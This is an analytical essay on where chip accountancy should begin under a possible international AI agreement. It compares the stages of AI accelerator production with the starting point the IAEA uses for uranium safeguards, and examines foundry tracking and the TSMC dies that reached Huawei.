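# Where chip accountancy should begin in the semiconductor supply chain

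## How an AI accelerator is made and what it means to account for one

An AI accelerator is the component that does the computation for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre processors are the best-known kind, and Google and Amazon design their own. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would have member states account for accelerators much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for uranium and plutonium. Under the IAEA's system, operators keep records of what they hold, governments pass the records to the agency, and inspectors compare them with what is physically there.

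Anyone drafting such an agreement has to pick a starting point, the stage of production at which full accountancy begins. From then on, operators record every item, transfer and loss, and inspectors check the records on site. Before that point, a plant might have a duty only to report figures such as its capacity or total exports. Nobody tracks individual objects, so the records would not show if one disappeared. In nuclear safeguards, paragraph 34 of the IAEA's model agreement sets the starting point for uranium and thorium. For accelerators, the candidates are logic wafer fabrication, high-bandwidth memory, packaging and server assembly. Starting earlier in the supply chain leaves fewer places where hardware can disappear before anyone has recorded it, but it also brings in factories that mostly make chips for phones and PCs.

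Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would monitor both accelerators and the data centres that house them, but they expect the accelerators to be the more reliable target. They argue that inspectors who looked only for data centres would miss too much, even though data centres are large and draw a great deal of power. As methods for distributed training improve, a state could split a training run that needs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators among twenty sites with 5,000 each. Such a site draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and roughly 500 data centres in the world already had more than 10 megawatts in 2023. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks that states would be reluctant to open to foreign inspectors. Accelerators are closer to what the agreement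 regulates, and they all come from fewer than twenty fabrication plants. Their argument assumes that the chips are counted early, because 5,000 missing accelerators would be hard to recover for the same reasons that a small site is hard to find.

### From a design file to a rack of servers

Take a B300, one of the accelerators in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It has two logic dies, which do the computing, and eight stacks of memory, all in one package. (A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory makes many copies of a circuit at once; a die is one copy, after cutting.)

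An AI accelerator starts as a design. Nvidia owns no chip factories and contracts out wafer fabrication, packaging, assembly and testing, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Google develops its accelerators with Broadcom, and Amazon's Annapurna Labs gets help from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The finished design is a computer file, and a stocktake can't track it because anyone who has the file can copy it without reducing anyone's stock.

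The file goes to a foundry, a company that makes dies to other companies' designs. The foundry buys blank wafers, which are not a promising place to begin accounting either. Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain* lists six main suppliers, including Shin-Etsu Handotai, SUMCO and GlobalWafers, and a blank can become almost any kind of chip. Over the following weeks, the foundry builds transistors and wiring on the wafer layer by layer, producing a finished logic wafer with a grid of identical dies.

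For the B300, that foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. Nvidia also names Samsung as a wafer supplier in its report, but Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced fabrication at about 90%. Nvidia reports that TSMC now also makes Blackwell chips in Phoenix, Arizona. The next generation, Vera Rubin, went into volume production on TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process early in 2026, according to press reports collected by the market research firm TrendForce.

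These plants serve a much wider market than AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into smartphones, PCs and networking equipment, with Apple and Qualcomm among the big customers. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell gaming processors on the same family of processes as Nvidia's accelerators. Most car chips come from older plants, but processors for automated driving increasingly come from newer ones. An inspector at a leading-edge fab would therefore see many wafers that have nothing to do with the agreement.

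The next step is wafer test, in which a machine lowers fine probes onto each die in turn and records which ones work. A saw then separates the dies. The number of rejects varies with the design and the maturity of the process. TSMC can do this work itself or send the wafers to a specialist such as KYEC, which tests many kinds of chips and which Nvidia names among its partners in Taiwan. Where TSMC both fabricates and packages, the dies may never leave the company. In that case there is no sale at this point, and perhaps no customs declaration, so an inspector would have to rely on TSMC's internal transfer records.

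Meanwhile, other factories make the memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies that the maker has thinned, stacked and wired together through the silicon. In the B300, each stack is twelve memory dies high. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM, and Nvidia buys from all three. The memory leaves the plant as finished stacks, each about the size of a fingernail.

Almost all HBM is used for AI, but the factories that make it can also make the standard memory used in servers, PCs and phones. *Masters of the Supply Chain*, by the industry analyst firm Creative Strategies, estimates that one wafer of HBM takes up the factory capacity of three wafers of standard server memory. Memory companies decide how to split their capacity between the two, and can change the split later. It is therefore hard to identify a factory or most of its machines as AI hardware, even though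 the HBM stacks themselves are easy to recognise.

Packaging is the step that first brings the logic dies and memory together, joining them into a single accelerator. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the dies and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them with short, dense links. The plant then mounts the assembly on a substrate, the base that carries the electrical contacts. Conventional packaging cannot provide enough connections for a modern accelerator, so production depends heavily on a few CoWoS lines.

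CoWoS lines package little besides AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates of the share that goes to the four designers differ somewhat (80–85% after TSMC's expansion in 2025 in one, over 90% for that year in another), but either leaves very little for phone chips. Packaging may not stay this concentrated. Domino Theory's *Taiwanese Packaging Ecosystem Adjusts to AI Boom* puts the shortfall in CoWoS supply at about 20% in June 2026. An equipment supplier told the outlet that Nvidia has secured more than half of TSMC's capacity, and that Broadcom and AMD are therefore turning to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs). OSATs package and test dies that other firms have made, and their customers include makers of phone and car chips. If the shift continues, AI chips will be packaged at more plants than in 2025, and more of those plants will also handle other kinds of chips.

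The accelerator then goes through final test, at the packaging company or at a test house such as KYEC. The tester runs it under power and heat, rejects failed parts and sorts the rest by grade, since a part with a faulty section may still be good enough for a lower-grade product. The tested accelerator can then go to a board maker.

The whole sequence takes months. In Epoch AI's model, logic dies are finished about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before, so a die typically spends around two months between the two stages. It can wait longer if memory is short. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes Blackwell chips that, at the end of the third quarter of 2025, had finished logic dies but still lacked memory and packaging. An account that began at the wafer would have to include that stock, wherever it was held, but one that began at packaging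 would omit it.

Contract manufacturers assemble the boards and servers. Nvidia's annual report names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet, and its list of Taiwanese partners adds Pegatron, Quanta and Inventec. These companies also build ordinary servers, and Foxconn makes phones, but individual plants can be very specialised. Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth* describes a Wistron factory in Texas with two production cells, one for GB300 boards and one for Vera Rubin-generation boards, which is scaling up to tens of thousands of boards a month. A GB300 board carries two accelerators and one general-purpose processor, so the number of boards differs from the number of accelerators. The boards go into servers, which go into racks.

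With delivery the chain widens abruptly. Up to this point an accelerator has passed through perhaps half a dozen companies. Now it may go to a giant cloud provider or to a small regional one, directly or through a distributor. (All of this describes the chain behind the American designers. Huawei and Cambricon design accelerators in China and rely largely on Chinese plants, and Epoch AI's estimates do not track them as designers.)

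### Keeping the books

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares nuclear accountancy with financial accounting and stock control, and for the basic arithmetic the comparison holds up well. A state divides its plants into accounting areas. Each area has a boundary, and the operator must be able to measure both what crosses the boundary and what is inside it. Often the area is simply the whole plant. The operator counts the opening stock, adds whatever comes in, and subtracts whatever goes out or gets lost. The result is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. At the end of the period the operator counts again, and any gap between the books and the shelves is material unaccounted for:

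unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − losses − closing stock

Suppose a server plant starts the quarter with 1,000 accelerators in its storeroom. It receives 6,000, ships 5,400 inside servers and scraps 30 that broke during assembly. At the end of the quarter, the books show 1,570 accelerators but the plant counts only 1,562, so eight are unaccounted for.

How serious the gap is depends on the material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes areas that hold separate items, such as fuel assemblies, from areas that process material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas. For items, the gap should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation, even if the cause turns out to be a clerical mistake. Bulk plants always have some gap, because nobody can measure tonnes of powder exactly. For a plutonium reprocessing plant, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of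 about 1% when the operator closes the balance. Inspectors there check whether the gap is bigger than measurement error can explain. Even if it is, the handbook treats the gap as an estimate of how much someone could have taken, not as proof that anyone did.

Accelerators are easier to account for than plutonium in solution because they are separate items that can be counted. But the unit changes during chip production, from wafers to dies to packages to boards, and the accounts need a rule for converting each unit into the next. The further upstream the accounts start, the more of these conversions they contain. Nuclear accounting avoids this problem because the IAEA uses grams and kilograms of each element, and a kilogram of uranium is still a kilogram after a plant turns it from an oxide into a gas.

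Losses are the other weak point. A dead die looks just like a working one, so a plant that wanted to divert good dies could write them off as scrap. Nuclear accountancy has a category for discarded material, which the operator must measure, or estimate from measurements, before removing it from the accounts. A chip agreement would need a similar rule. For instance, inspectors might retest a sample of the rejects or watch the plant destroy them.

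IAEA inspectors first compare the accounting records with the operating records, which show what the plant's equipment was doing, and with supporting documents such as shipping papers. They update the book inventory and check it against what the government has reported. Then they inspect the stock itself, counting items or testing some of them. Between visits, they can use seals and cameras to make sure the verified stock stays in place. The physical count matters even when the records look good. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls it the most reliable way to detect losses that build up slowly.

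Much of the system's strength comes from having both the sender and the receiver record every transfer, so a cheat has to falsify both records. If a packaging plant records a shipment of 6,000 accelerators, a server plant should record a receipt of 6,000. The IAEA routinely matches shipments and receipts of nuclear material in this way.

This check is missing only at the starting point. The IAEA's list of ledger entries includes a receipt for material that arrives there, but no earlier account exists to match it against. If a plant makes 10,000 accelerators and records only 9,000, every later balance can close while the other 1,000 sit in a warehouse. Inspectors would have to test that first number against evidence from outside the account, such as machine logs or deliveries of memory and substrates. The amount of such evidence varies from stage to stage.

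## Where nuclear safeguards begin and what they leave out

Uranium changes form several times before it can go into a reactor or a bomb. Mines either dig up the ore or dissolve the uranium underground and pump out the solution. A mill extracts the uranium, dries it into a coarse powder called uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake, and packs it into 205-litre drums. A refinery or conversion plant dissolves the powder, removes the impurities and usually turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant uses the gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so their fuel is not enriched.

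Full IAEA accounting begins partway along this chain, where the uranium becomes pure. Specialists call everything before that point pre-34(c) material, after the sub-paragraph that defines it. Sub-paragraph 34(c) is part of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's June 1972 model for the comprehensive safeguards agreements that non-nuclear-weapon states conclude under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA has since reinterpreted the starting point twice without changing the wording.

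### Paragraphs 33 and 34, clause by clause

Paragraph 33 is a single sentence that excludes material in mining or ore processing from safeguards. The exclusion has no size limit.

Under paragraph 34(a), a state that exports uranium or thorium to a non-nuclear-weapon state before the material has reached the starting point must tell the IAEA its quantity, composition and destination. This includes indirect exports, so a seller can't avoid the duty by routing drums through a third country. Exports for specifically non-nuclear purposes are exempt. Under 34(b), a state that imports such material must report its quantity and composition, with the same exemption. Where both governments report, the IAEA can compare the two figures, much as it matches shipments and receipts between plants.

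These duties require only reports, and only on material that crosses a border, so a state that mines uranium and stores the concentrate at home has nothing to declare under either. Some exports do not have to be reported either. *An Overview of Process Monitoring Related to the Production of Uranium Ore* (McGinnis, 2013) gives the example of Brazil, which exported ammonium diuranate, a form of concentrate, to France. Because France is a nuclear-weapon state, Brazil's agreement did not require Brazil to tell the IAEA. Any reports Brazil made were voluntary or came from contracts between the companies.

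Full accountancy begins with 34(c), which sets two conditions. The uranium must have a "composition and purity suitable for fuel fabrication" or for enrichment. It must also leave "the plant or the process stage in which it has been produced", or enter the country as an import. Once it meets both conditions, the rest of the agreement applies, including ledgers, regular reports and inspections.

Neither condition would work well without the other. Uranium gets purer from one tank to the next inside a refinery, and an operator and an inspector could argue for a long time about where it became pure enough to count. An exit is a definite place where somebody can weigh or sample the material. But a rule based only on exits would apply to every drum that left every mill.

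The words "process stage" in 34(c) matter for plants that do several jobs. If a state purifies uranium and makes fuel in one complex, accounting can begin at a pipe between two buildings. If the rule covered only material leaving the plant, accounting would not begin until the finished fuel left the complex. A chip rule modelled on 34(c) would need similar words for a company that makes logic dies and packages them itself.

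For imports, the event is arrival. Pure uranium enters the accounts when it comes into the country, and so does anything from a later stage, such as enriched uranium or plutonium. A state therefore can't get round the starting point by buying from further down the chain. (Material that is already past the line when an agreement takes effect comes in through a separate initial report.)

Uranium is much harder to remove from the accounts than to add. Under paragraph 11, safeguards end only if the IAEA determines that the material is used up, too dilute to matter for safeguards, or practically impossible to recover. An operator could not remove pure uranium from the accounts by mixing some dirt into it. A state can ask for exemptions, but for natural uranium these can't exceed ten tonnes in total at any one time, unless the IAEA's board sets a higher limit for all states.

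### Why ore and concentrate stayed outside

INFCIRC/66, the set of IAEA safeguards rules that preceded the model agreement, already excluded mines and ore-processing plants from its definition of a conversion plant. The general reason is in paragraph 6(c) of INFCIRC/153, under which the IAEA should concentrate on the stages involving material from which someone could readily make a weapon, and do as little as it can elsewhere, provided that this does not hamper safeguards.

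To make a weapon from uranium concentrate, a state needs a lot of it, and has to refine it and then either enrich it or irradiate it in a reactor and separate the plutonium. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Natural Uranium Conversion Plants* (Loden and Begovich, 2012) gives this as ten tonnes for natural uranium, and the goal is to detect a diversion of that size within a year with a probability of 50%. For plutonium, the significant quantity is 8 kilograms, so it makes sense for a limited number of inspectors to prioritize plutonium.

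Ore is also very hard to measure. McGinnis explains that uranium content varies so much within an ore body that a mill can't accurately measure how much uranium it receives. Some uranium then sits in large vessels as an uneven mixture or leaves with the waste, and the process chemicals limit the accuracy of the instruments. Regulators do not require companies to close a material balance at the mine. In the United States, they did not even require producers to report the concentrate they held on site, which generally entered the national accounts when it left for a conversion plant.

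Most of these difficulties end once the concentrate is in a drum. The owner can weigh, label and count each drum, and has good reason to, because it holds about half a tonne, worth around $60,000 at the 2009 price that McGinnis uses. In discussions at a conference in Windhoek, six of the seven top uranium producers said that the industry could detect the loss of a single drum. This is the industry's own assessment, but it seems plausible. The measurement problem is therefore a good reason to leave out ore, but a much weaker reason to leave out concentrate. The IAEA left out concentrate mainly to save effort. By 2009, 17 countries had production capacity, while conversion took place at a limited number of plants.

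This saving leaves a gap at the first plant under safeguards. According to Loden and Begovich, the two main concerns at a conversion plant are that the operator diverts pure product, or that it brings in undeclared concentrate and takes out undeclared product, exploiting the lack of an earlier record to match the plant's first entry. Suppose a plant receives concentrate containing 1,000 tonnes of uranium but declares only 950. If it also declares 950 tonnes of product, the books balance, even though 50 tonnes of pure uranium, or five significant quantities, have left without a record.

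The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Uranium Conversion Plants* (2017) lists understating the feed as one way to conceal a diversion. The defences it recommends are largely physical, such as visible pipework, few openings in the walls and checks on how much the equipment can process.

McGinnis describes another way to exploit the gap, without the government's knowledge. A group of managers or engineers at a mine could produce more concentrate than they declared, store it, and sell it to a state with a secret weapons programme. The scenario is hypothetical, but the IAEA's *Nuclear Security in the Uranium Extraction Industry* (2016) also calls the control of concentrate a potential weak link.

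During the 1980s, Iraq recovered uranium from phosphate rock at a fertiliser complex at Al Qaim. An undeclared plant near Mosul, Al Jesira, refined the concentrate into material for Iraq's secret enrichment programme. By the 1991 Gulf War, Al Qaim had produced more than 100 tonnes of uranium, or over ten significant quantities, and IAEA inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the war. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout, but producing the concentrate did not breach it, because paragraph 33 excludes that activity from safeguards and the concentrate never crossed a border. Iraq breached the agreement when it purified the uranium without declaring it, and the IAEA had no upstream record that would have suggested any was missing.

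### What the additional protocol asks for

The discovery of undeclared nuclear activities in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements led the IAEA to start a reform programme in 1993. The programme produced the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, which states can choose to adopt alongside those agreements. Two of its provisions apply to stages before the starting point of safeguards.

Article 2.a.(v) requires the state to declare the location, operating status and estimated annual capacity of each uranium mine and each plant that concentrates uranium or thorium. The state must also declare the year's actual production for the country as a whole, but it has to break this down by mine or plant only if the IAEA asks.

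Article 2.a.(vi) covers stocks of material that is not yet pure enough for 34(c). A state must report the quantity, chemical composition and use at every location with more than ten tonnes of uranium or twenty tonnes of thorium. It must also report the combined total for smaller locations with more than one tonne each, if that total exceeds the same ten or twenty tonnes. The duty applies to both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

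The same article also covers the non-nuclear trade that paragraph 34 leaves out. A state reports any such export or import of more than ten tonnes of uranium or twenty tonnes of thorium. Splitting a large order into smaller ones does not necessarily avoid the report, because successive shipments are added together over the year. Exports are totalled separately for each destination country, while imports are totalled across all suppliers.

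| What happens to the uranium | Safeguards agreement alone | With the additional protocol |
|---|---|---|
| A state mines it and stores the concentrate at home | No report | Details of mines and mills; stocks above the thresholds |
| Concentrate goes to a non-nuclear-weapon state for nuclear use | Exporter and importer report | Same trade reports |
| Concentrate goes to a nuclear-weapon state for nuclear use | No export report | No export report |
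| Concentrate goes abroad for non-nuclear use | No report | Reports above the thresholds |
| Pure uranium leaves the process stage that made it | Full accountancy | Full accountancy |

Neither set of rules yet covers sales like Brazil's to France, although since 1993 the IAEA has run a voluntary scheme through which states can report them. Nuclear-weapon states have also accepted fewer obligations than other states. In the protocol text published by the UK government (2024), the duty to declare mines and concentration plants covers only those involved in production for a non-nuclear-weapon state. The European Union's rules extend further upstream than the IAEA's. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) has separate articles on ore installations and on reports of ore shipments.

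None of the protocol's reports on mines or impure stocks amounts to accountancy. A state reports annual figures and may estimate its stocks. The IAEA can check these figures through "complementary access", which means visits to selected places to check for undeclared activity. In 2016–17, it used this right at Australia's Ranger uranium mine and at a uranium shipping company, according to the *Annual Report 2016–2017* (2017) of ASNO, Australia's safeguards office. Such a visit could reveal a hidden store or a mill running well above its declared capacity, but it would probably not reveal that twenty drums had gone missing since last year, because there is no running book inventory to check the drums against.

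### Moving the line upstream

For three decades, the IAEA took 34(c) to mean the output of conversion plants, which was normally UF6. In 2003, according to a March 2015 analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, an internal IAEA document called Policy Paper 18 moved the starting point back to purified uranyl nitrate. This is the solution a refinery obtains after dissolving the concentrate and removing the impurities. The new reading fits the text at least as well as the old one, because the solution is already pure and the later steps mostly change its chemical form.

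The change extended IAEA safeguards to Canada's Blind River refinery for the first time. Cameco, the refinery's owner, receives drums of uranium concentrate there from mines around the world and refines the concentrate into high-purity uranium trioxide powder. It then ships the powder to a separate conversion plant in containers that hold 9.5 tonnes each. When accounting started at UF6, the whole refinery was upstream of the starting point. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's records for 2004–05 show that the Canadian regulator was developing a new safeguards approach with the IAEA for the country's refining and conversion sites.

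In practice, safeguards accounting at Blind River starts slightly earlier than the policy paper's wording suggests. It begins when workers add drums to the production line, presumably because drums are easier to count than a solution in a pipe is to measure. Tens of thousands of other drums stored at the same site were not included. About twenty drums make up a significant quantity, so even 10,000 would contain roughly 500. Canada has had an additional protocol since 2000 and has to declare the stock once a year, but nobody has to report to the IAEA each time a drum arrives or leaves. If chip accounts began when a die entered the packaging line, a warehouse of unpackaged logic dies next to that line would be in the same position.

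Meanwhile, mills around the world were producing purer uranium concentrate. *Safeguards on uranium ore concentrate* (2013), a conference paper from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, examined this trend and raised the question of whether some safeguards should move back to mines and mills. By 2015, according to the Stimson Center, some suppliers were advertising concentrate as pure enough for fuel fabrication. A buyer of such material might not need a conversion plant, and accounting that began at conversion would miss it.

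The IAEA responded with Policy Paper 21 in December 2013. *Implications of IAEA Policy Paper 21 for the Nuclear Industry* (Mei, Lockwood and LaMontagne, 2015) describes it as a clarification that some concentrates and uranium-bearing solutions already meet the test in 34(c), even though they come before the product stage of a conversion plant. The wording of 34(c) makes this hard to dispute, because uranium that is pure enough and leaves the mill meets both conditions.

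The IAEA borrowed an industrial standard to decide how pure uranium must be for safeguards to apply. Moran, Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Activities Related to IAEA Policy Paper 21*, report that the limits come from ASTM C 753-04, a specification for the uranium dioxide powder used in reactor fuel, which sets a maximum concentration for each impurity. In June 2014, the IAEA sent the relevant parts of Policy Paper 21 to the United States and asked it to report any material that met the limits. Two drums of yellowcake can therefore look identical when only one meets the limits, and a mill that wanted to avoid inspections might have a reason to leave its product slightly impure.

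Uranium exporters had several reasons to object. Mills that had never done nuclear accountancy might have to start, and their governments would need regulations and staff to supervise them. Mei and colleagues point out that the IAEA would also have to find inspectors when it was already short of money and staff. The Stimson Center named Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan among the suppliers that would face new requirements, and it expected some member states to contest the policy paper. The IAEA maintained that its policy papers are internal documents, which it may adopt and apply on its own authority.

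That is awkward in a system where governments have to know what to declare, though it may be sound law. The researcher Cindy Vestergaard recommended that the IAEA make the starting point public, according to *Governing Uranium*, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's account of an event held there.

Policy Paper 21 is internal, so outsiders cannot easily tell what became of it after 2015. The public definition does not reflect it. The IAEA's 2022 glossary repeats the wording of 34(c) without any impurity limits, and its entry on the starting point does not mention the policy papers. The 2016–17 visit to Ranger took place under complementary access, the tool for places outside full accountancy. This is weak evidence, because Ranger's product may have been too impure to qualify, but nothing here suggests that routine inspections spread to mills in general.

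### Five tests for a starting point

The history of where uranium safeguards begin shows five tests that a starting point has to pass, although nobody chose that point from a checklist. The tests could be called recognition, coverage, remaining work, relevance and lasting identity.

Inspectors have to be able to recognise the item. They can't see how pure uranium is, so the IAEA has to send samples to a laboratory. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules simplify this by treating uranium as impure unless it is in the form of a purified chemical product such as UF6, uranium metal or uranium dioxide. An inspector can check a chemical name much faster than a list of trace impurities. But this rule also classes very clean yellowcake as impure, and that is the material Policy Paper 21 was meant to cover. A component that an inspector could identify by eye, or with a quick electrical test,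 would avoid this problem.

Coverage means that nearly all the relevant hardware passes through the chosen stage. For uranium, conversion looked like a good choice because there were few plants and most uranium had to go through one. Iraq avoided them by building its own plant. Later, some mills began to make a product that might not need conversion, so coverage can also decline as technology changes, even if the stage was the right choice at first. The accounts can't show that material bypasses the stage, because they balance even when half of it does.

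Inspectors also have more time to detect a loss when the missing item needs more work before it can be part of a usable system. The IAEA can give itself a year to detect the loss of ten tonnes of natural uranium because the uranium must still be enriched or used to produce plutonium. A year would be far too long for material that could go straight into a bomb. Similarly, a logic die is useless until someone packages it with memory, whereas a finished AI server could be running in another building the same week it goes missing.

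The starting stage should also bring in few irrelevant items. Phosphates, coal, mineral sands and rare-earth ores can all contain traces of uranium, so an account that began with rock would have to cover fertiliser companies and coal mines. Paragraph 34 avoids some of this with its exception for non-nuclear purposes, and paragraph 13 allows safeguards to end for uranium in products such as alloys and ceramics. Irrelevant items take up inspectors' time, and each new factory also brings an owner with trade secrets and a government that may object. Policy Paper 21 was contentious even though it concerned only the purest concentrates.

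Finally, each item should carry a lasting identity. A drum of uranium has a number until a worker empties it into a tank, where uranium from several mines can mix into one solution. After that, the accounts can track only an amount. For example, under INFCIRC/66, if an operator blended safeguarded plutonium with other plutonium, the share of the blend that stayed under safeguards could depend on its weight multiplied by the square of its fissile fraction. Numbered items return only at the end of the chain, when the uranium is in fuel assemblies. Chip accounts could track individual items more continuously, provided that each mark survives the next production step. A number on the edge of a wafer doesn't identify the dies after the wafer is cut, so the dies would need their own numbers.

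No stage is likely to be best on all five. Recognition and relevance usually improve later in the chain, where an object looks more like the finished product but less work remains to be done on it. Some failures are also easier to repair than others. Drafters can exempt irrelevant items, and manufacturers can mark components that are hard to recognise, but no improvement to the ledger will capture hardware that never passes through the chosen stage. Coverage therefore probably deserves the most weight.

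### Purifying a material and assembling a product

The comparison with uranium has a limit. Uranium is the same element throughout the supply chain, and plants purify it by degrees, so the drafters could have started safeguards at almost any level of purity. The IAEA has had to reconsider the threshold as the plants changed. An accelerator is assembled from parts, and a plant has either joined the logic dies to the memory or it hasn't. That step should therefore be easier to define in a rule than a purity threshold.

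A chip's logic dies and memory stacks come from separate plants, often in different countries and under different owners, so an account that began with the dies would contain no information about the stacks, and vice versa. Uranium accountancy has no real equivalent of this problem, because uranium concentrate does not need to be combined with a component from another factory before it can become fuel.

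The separate streams do give inspectors an extra check. Each B300 uses two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so a batch of 6,000 requires 12,000 working dies and 48,000 stacks. If a packaging plant received 56,000 stacks and declared only 6,000 accelerators, it would have to show the other 8,000 stacks, enough for another 1,000 accelerators, in its storeroom or its scrap, or explain where they went.

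Uranium and chips also differ in what a diverter could do with the material. Any state with a competent chemical industry can use most of the uranium material upstream of the point where safeguards begin. Iraq, for example, could refine its own concentrate because the chemistry is old and the plant can be modest. The danger of leaving a stage of chip production outside the accounts depends on which factories the diverter already has. A country that diverted blank wafers would still need a leading-edge fab, which hardly any country has, but one that diverted finished logic dies would need only memory and a packaging line.

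## Starting at logic wafer fabrication

Logic wafer fabrication is the earliest of the four candidate stages and the hardest to avoid, because every accelerator needs at least one logic die and few companies can make a modern one. But foundries also make dies for phones, PCs and cars, so someone has to decide which dies to track, and that is harder than counting them.

### From wafer starts to good dies

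The account would begin with a declaration of every advanced production line. US export law already contains a usable definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export-control office, counts a logic chip as advanced if it belongs to the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or if it has non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat in it. (The figures are names for generations of manufacturing process, and smaller ones are newer.)

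On a declared line, the operator would record each wafer start, when a blank wafer enters production, along with the wafer's lot number and the design that will go on it. Safeguards at Canada's Blind River refinery begin similarly, when workers add a drum to the line. Suppose a line opens the month with 12,000 wafers in process, starts 4,000 more, finishes 3,900 and breaks or rejects 60. Then 12,040 should remain, and any other number would need an explanation.

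Next, the unit changes from wafers to dies. The layout fixes how many dies fit on a wafer. If there are 60, then 3,900 finished wafers contain 234,000 dies, and after wafer test the good dies and the rejects must add up to 234,000. An operator can't easily falsify that total, but it can falsify the split between good and bad dies, which depends on the yield.

Foundries already keep most of these records. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, commercial chip designers and their foundries measure and analyse each step of production to control quality and protect their intellectual property, and the US Defense Department has explored doing the same for a chip in its GPS receivers. The records become less complete once dies leave the foundry. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, most traceability systems are custom-built,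 cover part of the chain and rarely share data across the rest. An industry standard, SEMI E142, links manufacturing data to a device's position on a substrate, but packaging companies with thin margins have been reluctant to adopt it.

All of these systems exist to find faults, and an operator that wanted to hide wafers would control them. Inspectors could start looking for outside evidence in deliveries of blank wafers, which set an upper limit on wafer starts. If they had access to the logs of the lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, they could get another figure, because each process needs a known number of exposures per wafer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes on-site inspections to establish how many chips a plant produces and what kind, with continuous monitoring as an option.

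The foundry is likely to give better coverage than any later stage. The bureau placed its own reporting duties on foundries because only a few can make the chips it controls, while the designers and packaging companies they deal with are far more numerous. The foundry also does well on remaining work, because turning a finished die into a finished accelerator takes months. That gives inspectors time to notice a loss, unless the diverter already has memory and a packaging line waiting.

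Relevance is poor, since roughly eight in nine leading-edge wafers would be counted unnecessarily. A threshold of 16/14 nanometres would also include older plants, where AI's share is presumably even lower. Lasting identity is also poor unless each die gets its own mark.

The remaining issue is whether inspectors can recognize the AI dies. If they could, they would be able to ignore the other eight wafers, and the foundry would be a very attractive starting point.

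### Can a foundry tell that a die is for AI?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, has drafted an international treaty on AI. In its treaty notes, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI accepts that AI chips and smartphone chips share some production processes but describes the chips themselves as "easily differentiated". An inspector could identify today's AI chips by their large amount of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the operation that dominates AI computation, though MIRI expects designs to change.

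This is convincing for a finished accelerator. At the foundry, though, the HBM hasn't been added yet, so the more obvious of the two signs is missing. An engineer with the layout could probably find the matrix circuits, but many phone processors and gaming chips also have some, so the engineer would have to judge how much matrix circuitry is too much. MIRI's proposal doesn't depend on recognising a bare die, because it would monitor HBM production, packaging, testing and server assembly as well as logic fabrication.

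The Commerce Department was much less confident when it looked at the same problem from the foundry's side. Since October 2023, it had warned foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and that customers might lie about what a chip could do.

A foundry may be unable to detect the lie even in principle, because a component's performance can depend on how it is packaged. If a process fits 100 million transistors into each square millimetre, a customer's order for a 250-square-millimetre die with about 25 billion transistors looks harmless. A packaging company can then join four of these dies into a component with about 100 billion. The foundry can measure each die correctly and still not know what component it will become part of.

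Keeping the packaging in-house doesn't fully solve this. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. It therefore relied on facts that companies can check. The process node is "immediately verifiable by the foundry", because the foundry chose the machines and recipes. The foundry and the packaging company can work out the transistor count together.

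### The dies that went to Huawei

By then, the department knew of a large example. In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key computing die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors, although Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. John Moolenaar (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. TSMC faced a potential penalty of $1 billion.

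Moolenaar, whose account relies on the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number of dies over 2023 and 2024 at "millions". That is at least consistent with the $500 million price. If a wafer cost $10,000 and produced 60 good dies (both assumptions), $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, or 3 million dies.

These were bare dies, so Huawei still had to get memory, have the dies packaged with it, test the results and mount them on boards. That work took months, which inspectors could have used to trace the dies. But nobody was checking where the dies had gone, and they were discovered only in the finished product.

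A count at the foundry would not have caught this. TSMC was not hiding wafers, so the wafer balance would have closed, and its books would have listed the right number of dies under the wrong customer. If the agreement covered only dies that customers declared as AI hardware, the account would have left out the Sophgo dies entirely.

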